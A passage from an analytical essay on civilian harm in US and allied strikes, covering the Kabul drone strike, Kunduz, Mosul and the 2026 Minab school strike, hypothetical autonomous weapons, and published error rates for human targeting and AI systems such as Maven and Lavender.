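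He recommended that, for urgent strikes in cities, the military adopt procedures against confirmation bias, share more of the overall picture during an operation, and review how it checks for civilians before firing. To counter confirmation bias, he proposed a "red team", someone in the strike cell whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation. That person could have asked how many innocent drivers in Kabul carry jugs. But a red team has only the same video, and it needs the standing to stop a strike when a general expects a bomb at the gate. The Pentagon still treated such challenges as voluntary in its 2023 Law of War Manual.

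The strike may have gone wrong because of the circumstances or because of the way the US picks targets. General Said called it unique and warned against applying his findings to other drone strikes. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* reports his reasons, which are substantial. In an ordinary counterterrorism strike, analysts spend days or longer building a "pattern of life", a record of what the suspect does and whom he meets. In Kabul they had hours, an attack seemed imminent, and the military had lost its sources on the ground.

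The critics reply that the same errors turn up where none of this applies. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that the cause of such incidents is "almost always an intelligence assessment problem", and that the military had received much the same recommendations many times before. Airwars found close parallels in declassified files from the war against Islamic State:

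- In Ramadi in 2015, observers saw a person dragging "an unknown heavy object". When reviewers replayed the video on a 62-inch television, the object turned out to be a smaller person. The strike had killed a child.
- In Raqqa in 2016, the US-led coalition watched a building for six hours and then killed at least seven civilians, having wrongly seen weapons and tactical vests.
- In May 2017, the coalition attacked a vehicle because of the speed at which it was driving, and killed two people whom reviewers quickly recognised as children.

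These cases show that the same kinds of errors as in Kabul also occurred when there was no threatened airport or evacuation. Airwars chose them from files about civilian harm, so they can't show how often strikes based on observed behaviour go wrong. Good Morning America quotes Milley defending the Kabul strike on 1 September by saying that the team had applied "the same level of rigor that we've done for years". If he was right, the rigor of the earlier strikes is also in question.

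General Said is probably right that more time would have helped in this case. A week of surveillance might have shown Ahmadi driving to the same office every morning, long before anyone reported a bomb plot, and coming home to a courtyard full of children. A longer watch helps if it shows analysts the person's normal life, but not if they just record more acts that bombers and aid workers have in common. In Raqqa, for instance, six hours of surveillance were not enough.

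The military may also have been unable to tell whether the Kabul mistake was unique. It corrected its account of the strike after reporters interviewed witnesses and found security-camera footage of Ahmadi's day. Few strikes take place in a capital city with a foreign press corps. In a remote valley in Yemen or Somalia, an identical mistake could have been recorded as a successful strike on a car bomb.

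### The same day with an autonomous weapon

Suppose the commander had instead sent an autonomous weapon to find and attack the car bomb. It receives the same 60 reports, the location of the suspect compound and the video from all six drones, and nobody confirms the target.

| Stage | Failure in Kabul | How the weapon would probably do | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | The cell took an aid worker for a bomber | About the same | People choose the compound, and the software learns from past analysts what looks suspicious |
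| Undetected civilians | The cell counted two people out of ten | Better | The software searches every frame, and a possible child stops the attack |
| Communication | Warnings and records did not reach the cell in time | Better or the same | Better only if other agencies connect their data to the weapon |
| Weapon effect | The cell did not foresee the fireball, then took it for proof | The same at impact, worse afterwards | The software judges the result from video alone |

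Better object recognition would not have saved Ahmadi. Good software would have correctly labelled the car he was driving as a white Toyota Corolla, but the error was about what he intended to do with it. To judge that, the weapon needs a rule that connects behaviour with bomb plots. If its makers derive the rule from analysts' past decisions, the software will learn to classify jugs as suspicious. They could do better by using video of ordinary days in Kabul to measure how many harmless drivers carry jugs and bags, which would bring the ratio for each act closer to 1.2 than to four. The software would also be unaffected by fear after the bombing three days earlier, but it would still start from the compound that people had given it.

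A badly designed weapon might also fire sooner. With the inflated ratio of four, the probability passes 90 percent after the fourth suspicious act. A weapon that attacks at that threshold could have hit the Corolla in mid-afternoon, as it left the aid office with four men inside. That strike would have killed Ahmadi's passengers instead of the children.

The weapon's best chance of doing better than people did is in spotting the child in the courtyard. They missed the child because they weren't looking for one, whereas software can search every frame for people. Suppose that a detector checks one frame per second and has a 5 percent chance of recognising a half-hidden child in each. If the frames were independent, it would have a 99.8 percent chance of finding the child within two minutes (1 − 0.95¹²⁰), but only a 37 percent chance within nine seconds. The true chance over two minutes would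 be lower, because a child under a tree in one frame is usually still under it in the next.

False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If it mistakes a shadow or a dog for a child in 1 percent of frames, then under the same assumption it would call off 70 percent of attacks over two minutes even when no child was there. A commander who believes that a car bomb is about to leave for a crowded airport will not want that, and may have the detector set to ignore weak signals, such as the one from the half-hidden child in Kabul.

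Better communication would depend more on the agencies than on the weapon. Software can instantly compare every stop on a car's route with a list of aid offices, if the office is on the list. It can also combine six video feeds without anyone making a phone call. But the CIA would have to send its analysts' observations to a military weapon during an attack, and someone would have to design a way for a late warning to stop the attack. A weapon that accepts no messages after activation would do worse than the strike cell, which a faster warning could have stopped.

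The missile would probably have set off the propane tank whether a person or an autonomous weapon had fired it, because a tank behind a parked car is hard to see from above. The more serious risk is in the assessment after the strike. If software reviews the video and treats a large fireball as a sign of explosives, it will record the target as correctly identified. People made that mistake in 2021, and reporters and Central Command's investigators eventually corrected them. Without such a correction, engineers who retrain the weapon on its own results would be training it to treat Ahmadi's working day as an example of how a bomber behaves.

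## The strikes on Kunduz, Mosul and Minab

In Kabul, analysts misread what a man was doing, but errors about buildings have other causes. In Kunduz in 2015, a US aircrew fired on a hospital whose coordinates were on the no-strike list. In Mosul in 2017, a bomb hit the intended house, but nobody knew that more than 100 civilians were sheltering inside. In Minab in 2026, US forces destroyed a school that their records still listed as part of a naval base.

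### Kunduz: a correct list that the crew did not have

Before dawn on 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship, which circles its target and fires from one side, attacked the Doctors Without Borders trauma hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. The attack killed 42 people. According to ProPublica, 24 were patients and 14 were staff. The other four were relatives looking after patients. ProPublica reports that the firing lasted over an hour, while the military said it lasted about half an hour.

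Afghan troops had asked for an attack on a government intelligence building that the Taliban had seized. US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016, and its commander, General Joseph Votel, explained why the crew fired at the hospital instead. They had taken off early to help troops under fire, without a full briefing or the no-strike list. In flight, the data link that could have supplied the missing information failed. After what the crew took for a missile attack, they moved to a wider orbit, and from there the correct coordinates pointed their sensors at an empty field. They looked nearby for a large building that matched the description from the ground and mistook the hospital for the target.

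They then had two chances to notice the mistake. When the gunship came closer again, the coordinates matched the intelligence building, but the crew trusted the description. Just before firing, the crew passed the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but didn't notice that the hospital was on it. Aid workers telephoned the military within minutes of the first shells, but the firing continued. The investigators blamed human error, faulty procedures and equipment failure, and the military disciplined 16 people.

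A collateral damage estimate wouldn't have helped at Kunduz. The 2015 method exempts aircraft guns up to 105 mm, the caliber of the gunship's largest gun, and an estimate starts only after someone has identified the object. The failure was in positive identification (PID), which depended on a description relayed by an American ground commander who could not see the building.

Software could have prevented this error more easily than the one in Kabul, by blocking any shot at coordinates on the no-strike list. But the crew left without their list because they were in a hurry, and troops in a hurry could also launch an autonomous weapon without a current list unless its designers make one a condition of launch.

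### Mosul: a house full of people nobody knew about

On 17 March 2017, Iraqi troops fighting Islamic State in western Mosul asked for an air strike on two snipers in a house. A US aircraft hit the house with one 500-pound guided bomb, and the building collapsed on the families sheltering inside. In May 2017, US military investigators led by Brigadier General Matthew Isler counted 105 dead, four of them next door, and could not account for 36 others. In the first days after the strike, some local officials gave totals above 200, possibly because they included people who had died in other houses.

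According to Isler, planners had chosen the bomb to limit the damage. His engineers calculated that the bomb alone would have damaged at most about a fifth of the building, mostly near the point of impact on the upper floor. They concluded that it had set off more than 1,000 pounds of explosives that Islamic State had placed in the building. Their evidence was residue from explosives that the bomb did not contain, and damage that did not match the point of impact. The coalition had not known about the explosives or the families. Bad weather had kept its drones from watching the area for two days.

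Some survivors and neighbours said there had been no explosives in the house. Fighters could have hidden them, so this testimony doesn't settle the matter. But the samples and calculations were the military's own, and outsiders could not repeat the tests. Human rights groups raised a different objection, asking why the coalition would use a 500-pound bomb against two snipers in a crowded district where the Iraqi government had told residents to stay at home.

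On both accounts, the coalition approved the strike without knowing that civilians were in the house, so the search for bystanders had failed. If the survivors were right, the bomb alone brought the house down, and the damage forecast was also wrong. If Isler was right, a secondary explosion killed most of the victims, and the 2015 edition of the US method leaves secondary explosions out of its estimates.

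The method's population tables might have given a better estimate than zero, but probably still one that was much too low. At the density used in the earlier examples, four people per 1,000 square feet by day, a house of 5,000 square feet would hold 20 people. The investigators counted 101 dead in the house itself. During a battle, civilians crowd into the strongest building on the street, and snipers have reasons to choose it too, so a regional average is likely to be too low for the houses that troops most want to bomb.

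An autonomous weapon could not have seen through the roof either. But if no one had watched a house for two days, its designers could have it treat the number of occupants as unknown instead of zero. This rule would be useful for human estimators too. It would prevent many strikes in cloudy weather, though, and the Iraqi troops under sniper fire would have had to wait.

### Minab: a school with a military label

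On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Saturday is a school day in Iran. When news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). One father collected his son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Another was waiting at the school door when the missile struck. He told The Washington Post that he later identified his younger son by the boy's shoes (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026).

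The counts of the dead differ. Airwars spent months matching names to victims and identified 157, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger. It puts the full death toll between 157 and 168, with 95 to 111 injured. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). That total consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Iranian state media have variously reported 168 dead, at least 175 dead, and 168 children and 14 adults dead. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva spoke of 150 students, according to Reuters (2026).

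Airwars' count is the most reliable because it is based on named people and nearly matches the prosecutor's. State media's figure of 168 children may be an early total death toll that someone later repeated as a count of children.

The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The New York Times (2026) reports that a fence was built between them some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures also showed that the watchtowers had gone, that the school had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and that its walls were blue and pink. The school had a website. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, nevertheless said in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. The school did not become a lawful target by being next to a base that may have been one.

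No public account gives the planners' collateral damage estimate for the building, if they made one. Analysts don't count people inside a purely military building, so wrongly labeling it as one would have left every child out of the calculation. With 157 deaths if the identification is wrong, even a 4 percent chance of that error means more than six expected deaths.

A correct label would also have affected the attack on the rest of the base. With a school inside the hazard area, analysts would have had to look for a smaller weapon, a different aimpoint or a time when the classrooms were empty. Attacking only at night would have been enough to keep the pupils out of danger.

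### How the label survived

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the US military's database of potential targets, and a particular agency or staff must keep each entry up to date. One person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry. Officials briefed on the investigation said that the DIA's "target coding" still marked the school as military, and that Central Command's officers used the agency's old data to create the coordinates for the strike.

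The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that at least one analyst noted the changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed to the system's deficiencies in 2020.

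| Opportunity to correct the label | What happened |
|---|---|
| Iran separates the school from the base, by 2016 | The DIA's entry stays military |
| An analyst records the change, 2019 | The note stays in an unconnected tool |
| Staff review the building several times | Nobody updates the database |
| Software displays warnings that target intelligence is out of date | Senior commanders bypass the warnings, according to CNN's sources |
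| Reviewers look over planned targets in the last day or two | Nobody removes the school |

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes CNN's finding that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If this is right, the commanders knew that they had not recently checked what the building was, even though they didn't know it was a school.

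It isn't clear how specific the warnings were. An alert that appears on every old entry doesn't distinguish the school from a barracks unchanged since 2010. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carry such an alert and 12 of those 600 have changed. Reviewers will find nothing wrong with 49 of every 50 flagged entries, and a commander in a hurry may start to treat the alert as a formality. But checking the flagged entries is the only way to find the 12 dangerous ones.

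The age of the images explains less than press accounts suggest. They were reportedly seven years old, far beyond the 90-day limit in the 2009 edition of the damage-estimation method. But images from about 2019 should have shown the fence, and probably the play area, which was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Newer images would have helped only if someone had studied them to see what the building was used for. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers normally have a computer compare old and new images of a target only after they notice an anomaly. A reviewer who expects to see a naval building may not notice the anomaly.

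Vetting by the intelligence agencies should also have tested the label, but US doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not known whether it asked for vetting. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the operation's speed and scale.

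The use of a Tomahawk removed one more opportunity to notice that the target was a school. Ships and submarines launch this cruise missile at coordinates chosen in advance, so nobody needed to look at the school that morning. In an ordinary air strike, a pilot might have seen the playground or the parents at the gate.

The US had made much the same error in 1999, when the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance "has suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin". In 2026 Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, whose analysts had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles.

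### An unpublished investigation

The public knows the findings on Minab only through officials, most of them anonymous, and the press. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that the formal investigation would include interviews with everyone from planners to the people who carried out the strike. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, said that a general from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April. Central Command then held on to them. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

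In July, about two dozen Democratic senators asked for the complete investigation and an unclassified version for publication by the 20th. In their letter, released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), they said they saw "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting of what happened". In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were telling colleagues to expect no release before the November midterm elections, although the investigation had been nearly complete for months. No release has been reported since.

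The administration has not accepted responsibility either. President Trump first blamed Iran, and said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

CNN's sources also objected that nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the imagery and intelligence on a notable strike. The US official replied that the independent investigation had replaced it, and that agencies with a role in the strike should not investigate it. This is a fair reason to keep the DIA from judging its own entry, but it doesn't explain why Central Command restricted the interview material to a handful of officers while commanders were still launching strikes in Iran and could have used the lessons.

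### Human error and reliance on AI

The first reports mostly attributed the mistake to people. In March, officials told The New York Times that it was a common human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Drawing on interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign, Albergotti wrote that AI would probably not have made such an error, because software can take in far more information than human reviewers and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

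By September, the emphasis had changed. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry listed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as contributing causes. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also includes AI-assisted targeting among the causes.

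The March and September accounts can both be true. Over many years, people labeled the building and failed to correct the label. Reliance on AI would help explain why nobody caught the error in the weeks before the war. According to The Washington Post, Maven Smart System suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites officials who said that it also helped choose the weapons. An officer who sees a building near the top of such a list, with precise coordinates and a recommended missile, could easily assume that someone has checked what the building is.

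That is a guess, because no public account describes how the reliance worked. It isn't established that Maven proposed the school. A former senior defense official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the US had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. The September reports draw on a nearly finished investigation, but until the Pentagon publishes it, outsiders can't tell whether staff skipped a particular check because of the software or merely worked faster with it.

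Albergotti's claim that AI would have avoided the mistake is true, at best, of software set up to check for it. The military used Maven while planning the campaign, but there are no reports that Maven identified the building as a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Post that "feeding current and accurate data into your model is your biggest challenge". He also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Both remarks are consistent with the software having worked correctly on wrong data.

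### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

Before 2025, another group, the staff who worked on reducing civilian harm, might have found the school. There were about 200 of them, some 30 at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to ProPublica. Former staff say around 90 percent of this work ended after Hegseth took over the Pentagon. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command refilled a handful of posts for the war with Iran. The center still exists because closing it requires Congress's approval, but Wes Bryant, who headed its branch for assessing civilian harm, says it has no mission, mandate or budget.

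Bryant told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the center's work on updating no-strike lists. Former colleagues say they would have begun mapping schools, clinics and the movements of ordinary Iranians months before the war. The mapping could have exposed the error because it would have started from civilian life in Minab instead of from the DIA's list of military sites. Analysts marking every school in the city could have found the one in the former naval building without first suspecting that the building's use had changed.

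A full team might still have missed the error. Bryant says the no-strike list was well known to be out of date while he worked at the center, though losing his job in the cuts may have influenced his view. The school had been separate from the base for at least seven years when the center opened in 2023, and nobody corrected the entry before the cuts began. But orders to plan a campaign would have given a full team a reason to look at Minab in particular, and most of that team had gone by the time the war began.

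Critics of the programme argue that the law of war and the targeting rules already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. Minab gives the first argument little support, because the existing rules called for verification and several offices could have supplied it, yet none of them caught the wrong label. The second argument has some merit, since properly checking every old target would have delayed the opening strikes or reduced their number. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings put speed ahead of verification.

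Nobody has said publicly whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it wasn't, the gap Bryant describes contributed directly to the deaths. If it was, one US database listed the building as protected while another listed it as a target, and simply comparing the two would have stopped the strike, as it would have in Kunduz.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff use more open-source information, such as internet material, and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. Humans still decide on each attack.

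These changes address much of what went wrong. A comparison with public maps could have shown the school's name, and a flag reading "possible school" is much harder to dismiss than one reading "intelligence over five years old". But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst removes a school from a strike plan but nobody changes its DIA entry, the same building may appear in the next plan, or in another system that uses the same data.

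The new flags also help only if the people who receive them act on them. Commanders had warnings in February and reportedly overrode them. A stricter design would lock a flagged target until a named analyst had looked at a recent image and recorded the building's use. No public account mentions such a lock or gives the number of wrong entries the new Maven has found. That number would be the best evidence that the changes work.

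### Why a correct classifier would have hit the school

Suppose the missile had been an autonomous weapon with a camera and excellent image recognition. Its target file contains the coordinates and outline of a two-storey building and the label "naval facility". Over Minab, the camera shows a building that fits this description at those coordinates. The software correctly matches it to the file with 99 percent confidence, and the weapon attacks.

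The software has only matched the building to its target file. It has not checked whether the building is a lawful target, which people had judged wrongly years earlier. Let *r* be the share of target files with a correct label and *c* the probability that the weapon matches a building to its file correctly. If the two errors are independent, the share of attacks that hit a lawful target is *r* × *c*. Better recognition raises *c* towards 1, but the share can never exceed *r*.

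The table shows the effect for 1,000 attacks, assuming that 98 percent of labels are correct, which is an invented figure. It counts every mismatch as a wrongful attack.

| Correct matches (*c*) | Wrongful attacks from wrong labels | From wrong matches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 20 | 49 | 69 |
| 99 percent | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 percent | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A manufacturer who improved recognition from 95 to 100 percent would eliminate 49 wrongful attacks and leave 20. An ordinary test would not reveal the remaining 20. If the engineers score the weapon against the military's own target database, the school in Minab counts as a naval facility, so an attack on it counts as a success.

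To prevent such attacks, the weapon needs evidence that doesn't come from the file. Its software could look for painted sports fields, playgrounds or crowds of children, and compare the site with public maps. If this check catches 80 percent of the wrong labels, wrongful attacks fall from 20 to 4, assuming perfect matching. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 lawful targets, it raises 49 false alarms and 16 correct ones, so about a quarter of its alarms are correct.

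If someone is available to review the flags, 65 reviews in 1,000 attacks is little work compared with vetting every target again. A weapon out of radio contact would have to hold fire on all 65, giving up 49 lawful targets to avoid 16 wrongful attacks. If the target is a building that will still be there the next day, holding fire mostly just delays the attack. The check would also have to run before launch if the weapon, like a typical Tomahawk, flies to fixed coordinates without examining what is there.

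## Measured error rates in human and AI-assisted targeting

The Minab example's figure of 98 percent correct labels was invented because no public source gives a real one. The same gap weakens a common argument for military AI. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quotes a key member of the Maven team as saying, "The machine can't be worse than a human." Testing that claim requires knowing how often humans choose the wrong target.

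Published figures on targeting errors count different things. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes. Four hit the wrong target and kill 30 civilians, and six others hit the right target but also kill ten civilians. The air force chose the wrong target in 4 percent of strikes and killed civilians in 10 percent, with 40 civilian deaths in total. Only the 4 percent is an error rate for identification.

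### What the Pentagon's archive shows

The US military writes an assessment when someone reports that a strike harmed civilians. It wrote at least 2,866 of them about the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The New York Times obtained 1,311 through freedom of information requests and lawsuits, and Khan (2021) analysed them for the newspaper. Those 1,311 cover strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. In 216 of them, the military judged the report "credible", meaning that the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties.

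The Times also visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had judged credible and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases, reporters found the exact point of impact and people who had been there. They checked the casualties against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

| Factor in the harm | Incidents in Pentagon records | Casualties in Pentagon records | Incidents at visited sites | Casualties at visited sites |
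|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 4 percent | Not given | 17 percent | Nearly a third |
| Undetected civilians | A fifth | Slightly under a fifth | 37 percent | Nearly three-quarters |
| Secondary explosions | Not given | Nearly a third | Not given | Half |
| Someone entered the area after launch | More than half | 10 percent | Not given | Not given |

Casualties here include the wounded. The rows overlap because one strike can go wrong in several ways. In Mosul, for example, the coalition didn't know about the families or, by its own account, the explosives.

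The main cause of civilian harm depends on whether one counts incidents or deaths. Civilians who walked or drove into the area after launch were involved in more than half of the incidents the military accepted, but usually only one or two of them died in each. A military that wanted to reduce deaths would start with crowded houses and stores of explosives, although protecting passers-by would prevent more incidents.

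The 17 percent figure is based on few cases. If it refers to the 35 sites where reporters found witnesses, it represents six incidents. Even if those sites were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 8 to 33 percent. The sample wasn't random, because reporters could visit only places they could locate and reach, and strikes that killed many people are easier to find. Still, the gap between 4 and 17 percent is large enough to need an explanation.

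### Why the official share is so low

Misidentification tends to go undetected, because an aircrew that mistakes farmers for fighters will report dead fighters. In July 2016, US special operations forces bombed the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported 85 Islamic State fighters killed. After accounts of civilian deaths appeared online, the military concluded that between seven and 24 civilians might have been "intermixed with the fighters". Khan documented more than 120 dead villagers, and survivors told her that no fighters had been near the houses.

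Larry Lewis, the CNA researcher who had pressed for calibrating the damage estimates, predicted this bias. In a dissenting footnote to the Joint Chiefs' 2018 study of civilian casualties, he and a colleague wrote that military reports would systematically undercount misidentifications when few troops were on the ground. Someone has to reach the bodies to learn that the people killed were civilians rather than combatants.

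In the 1,311 assessments, investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. They relied mostly on aerial video, which was often too short to show rescuers pulling people from the rubble. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal paper on such strikes, also criticises over-reliance on inadequate footage. Even if an investigator worked out the cause, the forms had no specific box for recording it.

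The military also rejected many reports before anyone watched a video. It closed about a quarter of the "noncredible" cases because the report lacked details such as a specific location, and more than half because it found no matching strike in its logs or too many possible matches. Some of those rejections were probably right, since people can mistake artillery fire or another country's airstrike for an American strike. But the logs were often incomplete, and the military often knew they were.

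A January 2017 strike on the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul shows how civilian deaths could go uncounted. The strike killed sixteen civilians, but the military saw no civilian casualties in its one minute and 22 seconds of footage from after the strike and rejected the report. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the Times.

When the military did accept a report as credible, it often undercounted the dead. About 37 percent of the credible cases began with on-the-ground investigations by journalists or aid groups, and in those the official toll roughly matched outside counts. In the others, the Times found a toll nearly double the official one.

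Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, replied that investigators may not be able to reach sites in hostile territory, and that the military's effort can be sincere even if its counts differ from outside ones. The lack of access explains why the records are poor, but it doesn't make them a better measure of error.

### Larry Lewis's figures and RAND's assessment

Lewis's 2018 CNA report on human control of autonomous weapons attributes about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification. For example, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper shot a farmer in a ditch after a firefight. Because this figure counts casualties, it is more comparable to Khan's "nearly a third" at the visited sites than to the 17 percent of incidents.

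The remaining difference may be real. Afghanistan had far more American ground troops, who shot at people they took for threats and could sometimes see afterwards whom they had hit. In Iraq and Syria, most of the harm came from aircraft attacking buildings, where hidden families and explosives greatly increase the toll. The Joint Chiefs' statement that misidentification causes "most" collateral damage incidents is much closer to Lewis's figure of half than to the archive's 4 percent.

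CNA also found that forces can make fewer mistakes without seeing targets more clearly. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan did more of the work during planning, for example by establishing what normal civilian life in an area looked like before an operation. Civilian casualties fell without apparent harm to the missions. A human error rate therefore depends on the force and the procedures it uses at the time, so a machine could have a lower error rate than the force had in 2008 but not lower than it had in 2012.

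Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, draw on several thousand real incidents, a larger collection than Lewis had used before, to find out where software might help. They suggest programs that warn of extra people near a target, compare new images with those used for the damage estimate, detect when a vehicle being tracked has been confused with another, and recognise symbols such as the red cross. The first two address undetected civilians, who account for most of the casualties at Khan's sites. Because the collection consists of cases in which civilians were harmed, it can show how harm happens but not how often a strike causes it.

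In 2022, RAND, a US research institute, assessed the Pentagon's procedures for handling civilian casualties. It found considerable weaknesses in how the military assesses and investigates harm, and found that practices differed between theatres. The assessment is a further reason to distrust the official counts, but it doesn't provide an error rate to replace them.

### The missing denominator

The 4 percent figure for misidentification is a share of the incidents in which the military accepted that it had harmed civilians. It excludes strikes that harmed nobody and any harm the military did not acknowledge. Like the other shares, it is not a rate per strike.

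The records would be a misleading human baseline, as a rough calculation shows. If the unreleased assessments resemble the released ones, the full archive holds about 470 credible cases. Khan puts US air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan at more than 50,000 over roughly five years. That total includes one country the archive does not cover, but it is good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate. On these numbers, about 1 percent of strikes harmed civilians, and 4 percent of those, or about one strike in 2,600, involved misidentification. That rate is not believable, and an autonomous weapon would have to be extraordinarily good to match it.

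The remedy is to start with a list of strikes instead of a list of complaints. Khan and the journalist Anand Gopal did this for their 2017 article *The Uncounted*. They surveyed three areas of northern Iraq, identified 103 air strikes there, and found that about one in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their figure includes strikes in which commanders may have foreseen and accepted civilian deaths, so the share of wrong targets must be lower. The areas had also seen heavy fighting, so the rate elsewhere may have been different.

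Estimates of the share of US strikes in this war that killed or injured civilians therefore range from about 1 to about 20 percent. Estimates of how often strikes hit the wrong target vary even more. No public study has taken a list of all strikes and determined what each target really was.

### The 10 percent reported for Lavender

The best-known error rate for a military AI system is the 10 percent reported for Lavender, Israel's system for listing suspected militants. Intelligence officers told +972 in 2024 that, about two weeks into the war in Gaza, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked. The officers said the check found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that the army then approved wide use of the lists.

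The figure is the share of people marked on the list who were marked wrongly, which is what a commander needs. Sampling error is a minor problem. With 300 names checked, a result of 10 percent could plausibly mean a true rate anywhere from 7 to 13 percent.

A larger problem is that the checkers compared the names with the intelligence files, so a mistake in the files would have made a wrong name look right. They also checked for affiliation with Hamas, but a civil servant, for instance, can be affiliated with Hamas without being a lawful target. Both problems would make the real error rate higher than 10 percent.

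The error rate also doesn't count the deaths of other people in the building. Suppose 100 attacks each kill the listed man and four civilian relatives, and ten of the listed men are civilians. The error rate is 10 percent, but 410 of the 500 dead are civilians. Under the reported allowances for civilian deaths, attacks could kill a very large number of civilians even if every man on the list were correctly identified as a combatant.

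The Israeli military denied in 2024 that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. If analysts did this thoroughly, they would have removed some of the wrong names before any attack, and the attacks would have a lower error rate than the list. The officers described checks lasting about 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. There is no public count of the names the analysts rejected. There is no published error rate for the lists Israeli analysts had compiled without Lavender, so the 10 percent figure can't show whether the software made the lists more or less accurate.

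### Maven compared with human analysts, 2017 to 2024

Maven's published accuracy figures are old and vary widely. In December 2017 the Pentagon tested the first version on video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. According to a report reposted by UAS Vision, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time in the first few days. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites the news site Defense One for a rate of about 80 percent a week into the trials, after the team had updated the software.

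The users in Somalia had a worse experience. Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven's detections there were wrong more than half the time, and that the special operations troops at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), also citing Manson, reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent.

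Some of this spread is due to terrain, and some may be due to the way people count. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software finds 80 of them but also draws 90 boxes around rocks and sheds. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but more than half of its 170 boxes are wrong. Journalists seldom explain whether by "accuracy" they mean the share of vehicles found or the share of boxes that are correct.

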